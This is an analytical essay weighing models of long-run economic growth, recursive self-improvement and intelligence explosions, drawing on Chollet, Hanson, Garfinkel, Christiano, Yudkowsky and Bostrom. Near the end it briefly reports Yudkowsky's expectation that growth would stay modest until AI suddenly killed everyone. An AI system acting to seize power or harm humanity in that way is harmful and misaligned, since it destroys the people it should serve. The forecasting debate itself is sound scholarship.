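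Even with a narrower test, people will disagree about particular cases. Fortune (March 2026) covered Karpathy's "autoresearch", an AI agent that runs machine-learning experiments unattended. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported that it ran 37 experiments overnight and improved performance by 19%. Fortune considered this close to recursive self-improvement but didn't count it, because the agent wasn't refining its own training. Karpathy's standard doesn't require that, since it includes compilers, which don't improve themselves either.

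### Chollet's loop that doesn't explode

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, accepts that the self-improvement loop is old and uses this as an argument against any explosion. In a 2017 essay, quoted at length in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls civilisation a self-improving system in which individual brains are mere modules. But he says this self-improvement has produced only "measurably linear progress in our problem-solving abilities". In the growth equation g = s·y^B, linear progress means B = −1, so y rises by the same amount each year. Its percentage growth therefore falls, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

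Chollet explains his reasoning most clearly in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He accepts that scientific progress feeds back on itself, since science makes computers and the internet possible and these help scientists. But as a field advances, its easy discoveries run out. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. Chollet compares this to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance still limits its top speed, and without air, something else would.

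Chollet cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings were roughly flat across that period in physics, biology and medicine, while the number of scientists grew exponentially. Chollet calls his conclusion about AI an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) makes a version of the same argument, in which AI models become central to building AI models, but adding computing power and agents leads to more and more waste and repetition.

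Crivello replies that humanity has "already gone exponential". He points to world population and to output per person over the past 500 years. He also uses Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which squeezes the universe's 13.8 billion years into one year. Farming starts 28 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and the Industrial Revolution about half a second before. Crivello concludes that we are already living in the singularity, but unlike Karpathy he expects it to speed up. He thinks that the supply of good brains limits progress, and that an AI that matched the best of them could run as a million copies.

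If progress means economic growth, the population and output figures are strong evidence against Chollet's view, and Yudkowsky makes the same objection. The calendar is poor evidence because people tend to choose milestones close to their own time. Crivello's evidence for a shortage of brains is also weak, because the enormous salaries AI companies pay for talent only show that researchers are scarce in one industry.

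Chollet and his critics may be partly describing the same history using different measures. Suppose scientists make two equally important discoveries every year. If each one raises the world's output by 1%, output grows exponentially, at about 2% a year, even though the rate of discovery is constant. If each adds a fixed amount of output, growth is linear. We can't tell which is happening from experts' ratings of the discoveries' significance. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science looks linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have the same problem.

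Chollet's account also has an internal difficulty. He says that science needs exponentially growing resources, such as scientists, computers and laboratories, to keep up linear progress. But these resources are products of the civilisation that he calls the self-improving system. If the system is civilisation as a whole, their growth is part of what it has achieved, and the linear result depends on counting only the discoveries.

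### Patel's questions and Karpathy's two curves

Karpathy's version is inconsistent about whether the growth rate rises or stays constant. When Patel asked whether AI would be continuous with the "hyper-exponential trend" in history, Karpathy said yes. He then said he had once looked for AI in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the output of an economy, and gave up when he couldn't find computers or smartphones there either. New technologies spread so slowly, he said, that they all average out into "the same exponential".

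Patel noticed that these were two different trends. By his rough figures, annual growth rose from nothing to 0.02% ten thousand years ago, then to 0.2%, and to 2% with industry. He asked whether AI would raise it to 20% or even 200%, or only keep it at 2%, as the internet had. Karpathy expected growth to follow the same pattern. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and at 20% it doubles in under four years.

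The table shows how far three growth paths diverge for an economy that starts at size 100 and grows by 2% in the first year. The linear column follows Chollet's pattern, the exponential column follows Karpathy's forecast, and the hyperbolic column uses the exponent of 0.55 that Roodman estimated from historical data.

| Years from now | Linear (B = −1) | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 0.55) | Yearly growth on the hyperbolic curve |
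|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 25 | 150 | 165 | 179 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | 427 | 4.4% |
| 75 | 250 | 448 | 2,380 | 11% |
| 85 | 270 | 547 | 14,400 | 31% |

The exponential and hyperbolic columns are close for the first 25 years, so it is hard to tell them apart from a few decades of steady growth. Karpathy also said that the exponential would get "extremely vertical", but any exponential looks steep at its right-hand edge on a linear scale, and a chart drawn in 1900 would have looked the same.

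When Patel pressed him, Karpathy said that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel offered the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. Karpathy replied that he was suspicious of pre-industrial records and that Patel was treating the revolution as a singular, magical event. Patel answered that it had involved no single key invention and had still made growth ten times faster. There are good reasons to doubt the early records, but growth can't always have been 2% a year. If it had been, Roodman's figure of $73.6 trillion for world output in 2019 would imply that output around the year 700 was only $400 a year, one person's subsistence income. That couldn't have supported the world's population, so growth must once have been far slower, though doubts about the data make it less certain how and when it rose.

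Patel's case for 20% growth is that AGI would itself be labour, as if billions of capable people joined the economy. He points out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades. Their growth shows how quickly an economy can expand when it has plenty of workers and can import technology, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import it from. Karpathy answered that computers had already replaced a great deal of human labour without changing the growth trend, though he said he was willing to be convinced either way.

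Karpathy needs a further argument to hold both that growth follows a single accelerating curve and that it will stay at about 2%. If the curve still applies, growth should eventually rise above 2%. Falling birth rates might explain why the curve no longer applies, but in that case the explosion was under way until about the 1960s and has been dying down since, and AI would have to revive it.

In the other consistent version of this view, growth is steady rather than accelerating. Suppose that each generation needs twice as much research effort to get the same percentage improvement in technology. Better tools then have to double what researchers can do every generation just to keep growth at 2%. Compilers, the internet and AI could all be essential to progress without causing a visible bump in GDP, and Karpathy found no such bump when he looked. This is probably the best reading of his position,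 and it makes sense of his remark that AI is "business as usual". But a self-improving civilisation with a constant growth rate isn't an explosion in Good's sense. And since 2% growth can't go back more than a few centuries, it must have begun with an acceleration, most likely the Industrial Revolution, which Patel had offered as his example of a jump.

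## The view that growth came in a few separate jumps

Growth of about 2% a year must have started at some point, and a jump is the simplest way to picture that start. On this view, economies grow at a roughly constant rate for a very long time and then, rarely, jump to a much faster one, as they did with farming and again with industry. People who believe in a single accelerating curve recognise the same three phases of foraging, farming and industry. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, the fast growth of the industrial phase could reflect either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new growth mode.

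### Hanson's sum of exponentials

The view got its mathematical form from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that he revised in 2000. He treats world output Y as the sum of several sectors, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate:

Y(t) = a₁·2^(t/D₁) + a₂·2^(t/D₂) + a₃·2^(t/D₃) + …

Here D is a sector's doubling time and a is its size at date zero. Each sector grows at a constant rate. The total's growth rate is the average of the sectors' rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it rises as the fastest sector's share rises. A growth mode is a period in which one sector makes up most of the total.

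Hanson fitted this equation to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, and the best fit needed four terms. He could name three of them. The term that doubles every 58 years seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. He therefore tried a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

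C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is large, growth switches abruptly to the new mode's rate once that mode becomes larger, and if a is close to 0, the two rates blend slowly. Hanson prefers this formula, which needs only three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | Start of the data | 224,000 years | Start of the data |
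| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology. He calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, by which he means relative to the speed of the new mode. In years, the industrial transition was shorter. His figures imply that growth took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the farming rate, but only about 430 years to go equally far towards the industrial rate. At the full industrial rate, the economy would double 68 times in those 430 years.

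The date of 2020 for industry puzzled early readers. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), a mailing-list exchange, Hal Finney says he first took a nearly identical date, 2019, for a typing error. The date marks when the new mode overtakes the old one, long after its effects on growth appear. On the same fit, industry had already doubled the farming growth rate by about 1540, so a single smooth transition can have start dates almost five centuries apart.

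Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. The comparison is not quite fair, because each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. The evidence for the foraging mode is also thin. Hanson uses two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE, and the geneticists who supplied them said only that they could not rule out exponential growth. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

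Growth since 2000 can test this view without relying on ancient data. Hanson's preferred fit implies that world output would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as growth sped up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. On Roodman's figures, output only doubled. Slow recent growth is therefore a problem for this version of the jumps view as well as for the hyperbola.

### How a fast sector stays out of sight

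In the plain sum, the industrial sector grows by 4.6% a year from the beginning. The table, calculated from Hanson's doubling times and dates, shows that this growth adds little to the total at first.

| Year | Fast sector's share of world output | Its contribution to growth, percentage points a year | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.04% | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 1750 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.7% |
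| 1800 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 1850 | 11% | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1903 | 47% | 2.2 | 2.7% |
| 1950 | 82% | 3.8 | 4.0% |

Between 1700 and 1800 the sector grew a hundredfold, yet at the end of that century it added less than a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. It would have been hard to detect even in perfect figures for total output, though a narrower measure, such as a count of scientific journals, might have shown it more clearly. Hanson points out that the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the fast sector was the spread of specialised knowledge.

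The economic historian Anton Howes makes a similar point about individual inventions in the discussion below Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. An astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was agriculture. Today agriculture is a small sector, so improvements there barely change total output either.

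A small sector that grows quickly is poor evidence that a jump has begun. Hanson notes that such sectors almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else starts to grow at its pace.

### Projecting the next mode

Hanson assumes that the next jump, if there is one, will resemble the earlier ones. He adds an older mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. The doubling time then halved 7.3 times on the way to foraging, 7.9 times on the way to farming and 7.2 times on the way to industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he calls these changes "remarkably consistent", with each mode growing 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. If industry's doubling time of 6.3 years halved a similar number of times, the new doubling time would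 be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The timing is much less consistent. Output doubled 8.9 times because of foraging and 7.6 times because of farming. If industry had lasted for as many doublings, its successor would have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072. Hanson also counts the doublings of the dominant mode rather than those of total output, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The first two dates had already passed without a successor when he wrote, and the later dates depend on animal brains or on a different way of counting.

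Hanson checked the method by refitting the CES model with data up to 1900 only. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but the date at which industry became the larger mode moved from 2020 to 2060. He concludes that the model estimates growth rates better than dates. Even its growth rates are uncertain, since the world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. Applying the same ratios to the 19 years that the latest doubling took gives a next doubling time of four to seven weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

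His simulated transition comes with almost no warning in the growth figures. The new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, say from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, it raised the growth rate by less than 0.4%, far too little to detect. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040. He chose 2041 only for illustration, and a transition starting in another year would look much the same.

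### What changed at the Industrial Revolution

Hanson's equation describes jumps but does little to explain them. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the most recent jump, the Industrial Revolution, was probably a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began. He holds this view loosely and thinks a noisy version of the single curve is about as plausible.

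His main reason is that economies before and after the revolution seem to have depended on different things. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water power existed, but nobody could store or transmit it. These constraints on energy loosely limited how much one person could produce. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree. Transport was slow, agriculture dominated the economy, and contempt for commerce was widespread. Modern financial, legal and political institutions didn't exist, and organised research played almost no part in growth. Garfinkel recalls from a history of the Chinese economy that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets.

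He also argues that population is a poor explanation for where the revolution happened. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, but most of the key inventions came from Britain. Kremer's model doesn't predict which countries will be rich, but it does assume that each person is equally likely to invent something, so China should have produced far more inventions than Britain. Population size also can't explain why South Korea's growth rate was perhaps ten times North Korea's for much of its history.

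Roodman replies that economists already count institutions and culture as technology, because technology in their models means anything that lets a society produce more from the same inputs. A larger population contains more societies that try out different arrangements and copy the ones that work. This is a good defence of Kremer's equation, but it makes the equation harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can then be counted as an effect of population. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way inventions do.

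### Allen's account of wages and coal

The economic historian Robert Allen connects several of these differences. As Garfinkel summarises his account, expanding trade networks caused a boom in early modern England, especially in textiles, and the boom pushed wages unusually high. England also had large, accessible coal reserves, and people were already burning coal in place of wood.

Those two prices made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Suppose a machine costs 20 a year to run and does the work of one labourer. An employer will buy it if labourers earn 30 a year, but not if they earn 10. If expensive fuel raises the machine's cost to 40 a year, it is unprofitable at either wage. A country with cheap labour therefore has little reason to develop such a machine, however inventive its people are, and Malthusian economies tend to have very cheap labour. Trade and manufacturing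 also spread literacy and numeracy, which helped England develop the machines that ran on coal. Growth that had depended on trade then began to depend on invention, and it spread to other countries.

This explains why the break happened in England and why it could sustain itself, but it dates the beginning less clearly than it seems to. Garfinkel accepts that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century and that growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, largely through trade and the arrival of American crops. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argues for continuous acceleration in the same discussion, replies that this kind of earlier rise is mostly what he wants to forecast. The boom before the steam engine is as relevant as the engine itself to predicting when growth will next speed up.

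### A sudden break with slow causes

Unified growth theory is a group of economic models meant to explain both the long stagnation and the break with one set of rules. Roodman considers Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model perhaps the most comprehensive of them.

Galor and Weil start from the same Malthusian loop between population and technology as Kremer, but let parents choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give each of them. Schooling is costly, and its main benefit is helping people cope with unfamiliar methods, so it is worth little when methods hardly change from one generation to the next. Below a certain rate of technological change, parents choose no schooling.

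Suppose that technology improves by 1% per generation when there are 100 million people, that this rate rises in proportion to population, and that schooling is worth paying for only when the rate is above 4%. While the population grows from 100 million to 400 million, income per person stays flat and nobody goes to school. After that, some parents begin to pay for schooling. Their educated children improve technology faster, which makes schooling worth more to the next generation. Output now grows faster than population, so income per person rises. Eventually parents prefer a few well-educated children to many uneducated ones, and birth rates fall. A record of incomes would show a sudden break, even though the population growth that led to it had been going on for many centuries.

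The takeoff in this model could be dated to the slow rise in population, the point when schooling becomes worthwhile, or the visible rise in incomes. The second is the best start date because a self-sustaining feedback loop between schooling and technology begins then, even though people living at the time could hardly have noticed it. The earlier rise in population was a necessary cause, since a world stuck at 300 million people would never have taken off. But a takeoff is a change of pace, and the pace changed only modestly during that rise. Those earlier centuries resemble the "preconditions" that Rostow placed before Britain's take-off.

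Galor and Weil's model has no fast-growing sector during this hidden phase, only a slowly changing variable approaching a threshold. In Hanson's sum, by contrast, a tiny industrial sector already grows at its full rate long before the break, so a careful observer could in principle find it.

### Roodman's objection about seeds

Hanson's sum leaves open where new sectors come from. Roodman complains that, taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every past and future revolution were present when the data begin, but too small to measure. He wants a law of motion, meaning equations for how the current state of the economy determines what happens next. In his paper, he accepts that one can be derived for the sum, although Hanson doesn't use it. Under that law, each sector grows at a fixed percentage rate. The law describes how existing sectors grow, but not how new ones begin.

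The literal reading gives strange results with Hanson's own numbers. Combined with Roodman's figure of $741 billion for world output in 1820, the plain sum implies an industrial sector worth about $30 billion that year. Going back in time, the sector halves every 15 years, so by about 1430 it is down to $400 a year, one person's subsistence income. In Roman times it would have been worth far less than a trillionth of a cent. The sector must have started at some point, but we can't get the date from the equation.

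Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may simply get more chances to discover one. Neither explanation needs ancient seeds, but both bring back much of the single-curve view, because the size of the economy influences when growth speeds up. In his preferred fit, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times over the 8.9 doublings of output that foraging produced, and 7.2 times over the 7.6 that farming produced. Those ratios correspond to a growth exponent B of 0.89 and 0.95, so over long enough periods, growth in Hanson's model speeds up with output about as much as it does in Kremer's.

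This view may even lead to the same result, a finite-time singularity. Roodman points out that if each jump shortens the doubling time more than a hundredfold, the jump after next could come within days and bring doublings measured in seconds. The waits between jumps would shrink so quickly that infinitely many jumps, each followed by exponential growth, would fit into a finite period. Hanson doesn't expect an endless series, because he thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

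Roodman nevertheless takes the idea of jumps seriously, partly because of a test of his own smooth model. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he fits the model to world output up to 1700 and simulates many paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeats the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and actual output is again above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row would be unlikely by chance, so he concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern.

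He still sees no simple set of equations that produces one jump after another. Garfinkel answers that models with phase transitions are easy to build, for example one in which industry overtakes agriculture once technology has matured enough. Such models do have a law of motion, but they mostly explain a single transition that their builders already knew about. They are little help in predicting how many more transitions will come, or when.

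### Christiano's objection about long lists

Christiano argues that a long list of causes, like Garfinkel's list of differences, makes a jump less likely unless there is a reason for all of them to change together. If seven independent changes each raised the growth rate by 40%, together they would raise it more than tenfold. If they arrived at random over two thousand years, growth would step up every three centuries or so, and the record would look like gradual acceleration. It would look like a jump only if all seven arrived within a century or two.

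Garfinkel replies that we can believe the changes came together without knowing why, just as we can believe other historical facts that we can't explain. He adds that the changes probably weren't independent, since historians describe chain reactions in which one change helped to cause another. In Allen's account, for example, trade raised wages, higher wages encouraged the use of machines, and manufacturing encouraged schooling. Garfinkel admits that such explanations are never entirely satisfying.

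Christiano replies that whether the changes really came together is what is in dispute, so listing them adds nothing to the case for a jump before one looks at the evidence. That seems right if the changes are only listed. But if each change made the next more likely, we should expect them to cluster, and the argument then depends on how strong those effects were. The economic record before 1700 is probably too poor to settle that by itself.

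He also prefers continuous acceleration because a model with three exponentials has more parameters and still fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel doesn't expect the global transition to look like two exponentials added together, because countries industrialized at different times. That would explain the poor fit, but it also means the jump model predicts less.

The two men disagree less about farming. Christiano accepts that growth could change abruptly when farming overtakes foraging as the main source of food, because one process with its own growth rate replaces another. He thinks AI could work similarly. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points a year or two later. He still doubts that this would count as a fast takeoff in his sense.

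### A separate start for each jump

If growth came in jumps, the takeoff has no single starting date. On Hanson's preferred fit, farming made growth about 240 times faster and had become the larger mode of growth by about 4900 BCE. Industry then made the underlying rate about 150 times faster again. It began somewhere between the sixteenth century and the twenty-first, depending on whether one counts from its first effect on growth, from the English inventions or from its dominance of world output. The two jumps have separate starting dates, even though industry could hardly have come about without farming.

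Both changes were takeoffs, but neither was an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, since people did the inventing. A jump driven by AI would need its own start date, which could not be inferred from the long acceleration before it. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* says that if growth comes in jumps, growth in the current mode may stay slower than a continuously accelerating curve implies, until a new mode begins that may be substantially faster. Garfinkel doubts the long curve, but still thinks that two past jumps alone would justify odds above 50% for at least one more.

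## The view that an intelligence explosion starts only when machines do the research

The narrowest view of an intelligence explosion excludes every jump that Hanson describes, because people did the inventing in all of them. Designing a better steam engine does not make the engineer a better designer. Good's argument requires the product of each round to do the designing in the next. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, writes that once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who built it, it "improves the thing that does the improving" when it improves itself.

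Yudkowsky makes the fullest case for this view. He debated it at length with Hanson in 2008 on their shared blog and returned to it in a 2013 paper. He accepts that history contains earlier breaks as large as the one he expects from AI, but he doesn't think human progress since farming began is one of them.

### Life, brains and the part that stayed fixed

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (2008) dates the first great break to the first molecule that copied itself. For nine billion years before that, nothing accumulated. A star that burned unusually long did not pass the trait on, so later stars were no more likely to have it. A self-copying molecule sometimes makes faulty copies, and a few of these copy themselves better than the original. They become common and make errors of their own, so the search for better copiers always continues from the best found so far.

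The second break came with brains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can design almost anything and pass on their skills through language and writing. Yudkowsky (2013) compares the speed of evolution with that of human design in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

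Farming and industry are missing from this list. Yudkowsky told Hanson that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. Farming produced many more people, poorly fed and perhaps thinking slightly worse, but did not change how they thought.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a process from the things it produces. Natural selection made cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats don't redesign it. A few of its products did change how it works, such as sex, which gave it a new way to combine genes. Similarly, people produce sciences and machines, and each discovery opens the way to others, but the human brain keeps "running untouched in the background". Yudkowsky compares this to someone jumping from island to island, who reaches better and better islands because good ones tend to lie near better ones, even though the jumper's legs don't change.

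This argument doesn't require machines. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also counts genetically engineered people and people with brain implants as possible self-improvers, but he concentrates on AI because software is much easier to rewrite than neurons. The change to the designer must also be large. In 2008 he guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might cut the world economy's doubling time to about seven years, which would be faster growth but not an explosion.

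### When improvements reach the designer

Yudkowsky's simplest illustration is a worker with a wheelbarrow. If the worker pushes at a constant speed, the distance covered grows by the same amount every hour. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to computer chips. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, have doubled the speed of chips about every 18 months. Suppose the engineers were themselves programs running on those chips. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the second would take 9 months and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Growth that was exponential with constant-speed engineers becomes hyperbolic, with B = 1, when the engineers speed up along with the chips. Yudkowsky doesn't take the 36 months literally,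 since experiments and factories take time and chips have physical limits. He claims only that engineers whose thinking speeds up should comfortably outpace those who think at a constant speed.

Yudkowsky also rejects Hanson's projection from earlier jumps for this reason. He borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In American data, low unemployment had gone with high inflation, but when the central bank tried to exploit this pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted. Every growth rate on record comes from a period when human brains did the inventing, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for the old trends to continue once machines do it. Hanson answered that economists had tested their concepts for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his own. Lucas's argument is a good reason to distrust projections from the old growth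 trend, but we can't use it to predict the new one.

A loop that reaches the designer can also die out. Yudkowsky describes this with a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. In AI, k is roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he imagines running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. The first pass makes it 20% faster. The time this saves lets it find a further gain one-fifth as large, or 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. The gains add up to only 25%. In general, when k is below 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k.

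EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer to what Good had in mind. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it won a championship without having played a human before. It also had rules for inventing rules, which it could rewrite too. Yudkowsky considers it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. This supports Hanson's point in his debate with Yudkowsky that a system able to change its own design need not have the wisdom to change it well.

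The pace also depends on the generation time. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to resemble the faster case, because an AI could rewrite its software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

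### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes landmarks for dating a takeoff. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline, roughly the general ability of an ordinary adult with modern tools and information. It ends at strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. In between, the machine may pass the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. By this definition, a takeoff can begin while people still do most of the research.

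The crossover matters because Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as skilled design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. Most of that effort comes from people until the crossover, after which most of it comes from the machine and so increases as the machine becomes more capable. Salamon instead requires the machine to be better at design than its programmers. A thousand mediocre copies could do most of the design work without any of them meeting her condition.

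One objection is that doing "most" of the work is a matter of degree. Suppose people add 10 points a year to a machine's ability, and the machine adds half a point a year for every point it already has.

| Year | Machine's ability | Points added per year | Machine's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 15 | 17.3 | 42% |
| 2 | 37 | 28.5 | 65% |
| 3 | 74 | 47.1 | 79% |
| 4 | 135 | 77.6 | 87% |

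The crossover comes after about 15 months, but the pace of improvement rises by 65% a year both before and after it. This machine would keep improving even if the human researchers stopped work on the first day, when it was doing only 5% of the work. By contrast, EURISKO did much of its own rewriting and still stalled. So a machine's share of the work is a poor guide to whether the loop can sustain itself.

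Yudkowsky's k is a better criterion, though it is much harder to measure. It also answers the objection about degrees, because a gradual change can still produce a sharp start. The physicists in Chicago pulled out a control rod a little at a time, so k rose gradually. After each early pull the neutron level climbed and then levelled off, but after the last one it kept climbing.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts recursive self-improvement much earlier, with AI research in which people still do almost all the work. One of its examples of partly automated AI research is a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Karpathy's usage is broader still, since it includes steam engines and alphabets, which involve no AI. Anyone who holds the narrow view and accepts the paper's usage has to make research by machines part of the meaning of "explosion"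 or state that condition separately.

### AI as labour

Patel claims that AGI would itself be labour, whereas earlier inventions only made workers more productive. This version of the narrow view doesn't require a machine cleverer than people. If a spreadsheet doubles what an accountant can do, a country with 1,000 accountants has the equivalent of 2,000, and further copies of the spreadsheet add nothing. But if a program can replace an accountant, each additional copy is equivalent to another accountant.

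Karpathy was right to reply that computers had already replaced much human labour, but they took over particular tasks and people moved on to the rest, so the supply of people still limited the economy. Patel's argument depends on AI that can do those remaining tasks too, so its strength depends on how much of the economy that AI could cover. Karpathy guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that can be done from home. If he is right, most work would still require people or robots.

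Patel thinks that growing populations drove much of past growth and that AI could replace the extra people rich countries no longer produce. This weakens the contrast with history, because in Kremer's model, too, extra output led to extra labour. An AI that can do a worker's job would restore that link, but copying it could take minutes, whereas raising a child takes about twenty years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes recent models in which AI systems reduce the computing power they need, so that the same computers can run more of them, and calls the result "a labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks that larger, faster and above all better-designed minds would matter far more than additional ones, and points out that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output.

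The two versions would also look different in economic data. Patel's 20% growth would be visible in output figures. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. If so, output figures would never show the start of the explosion.

### Writing, schooling and science

One reader of *Recursion, Magic* asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Writing, schooling and science changed how people think, and they made later inventions easier.

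Yudkowsky accepts that these were exceptions to his rule, and that writing and science were powerful enough to shape human history. But he calls their effect on the brain "comparatively shallow". He argues that no training can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, and that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment achieves nothing.

The chimpanzee comparison shows that science needs something like a human brain, but not that the brain contributes more than culture does, because a human raised without culture wouldn't do science either. The researcher Quintin Pope, whom Patel cites, makes a point similar to Vinding's about unchanged brains. People seem to have had their present cognitive architecture 60,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. For the 50,000 years in between, people had brains capable of farming but lacked the culture it required.

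Yudkowsky also answers the claim that ordinary tools are recursive. Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned to use better tools to build better tools, didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse might make someone 10% better at some tasks, but people still had to do most of the work of improving computers. If every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, things might have gone very differently. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, illustrates the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. After 50 years he still receives $500 a year. If he had reinvested the payments at the same rate, he would receive more than $5,700 a year.

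This argument works well against the computer mouse but less well against writing. People used writing to teach mathematics, mathematics to build computers, and computers to do more science. They reinvested the gains, though slowly and with a lot of waste.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the growth record. If changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. On Hanson's figures, the three speedups were about equally large. He also doubted that writing caused farming, since few early farmers could write, or that scientific thinking caused industry, since such thinking had appeared in many earlier times and places. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory.

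The data on foragers are too poor for Hanson's comparison to be strong evidence, but the shift to industry is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Growth became many times faster with no change in the brain, so improving the designer can't be the only way to get a large speed-up. The narrow view is still consistent with this, because it needs only the weaker claim that a much better designer would be enough to cause one.

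### Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration

Machines could take over AI research without an explosion following. Thorstad grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating for long enough to produce an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, and Thorstad thinks such a large claim needs very strong evidence.

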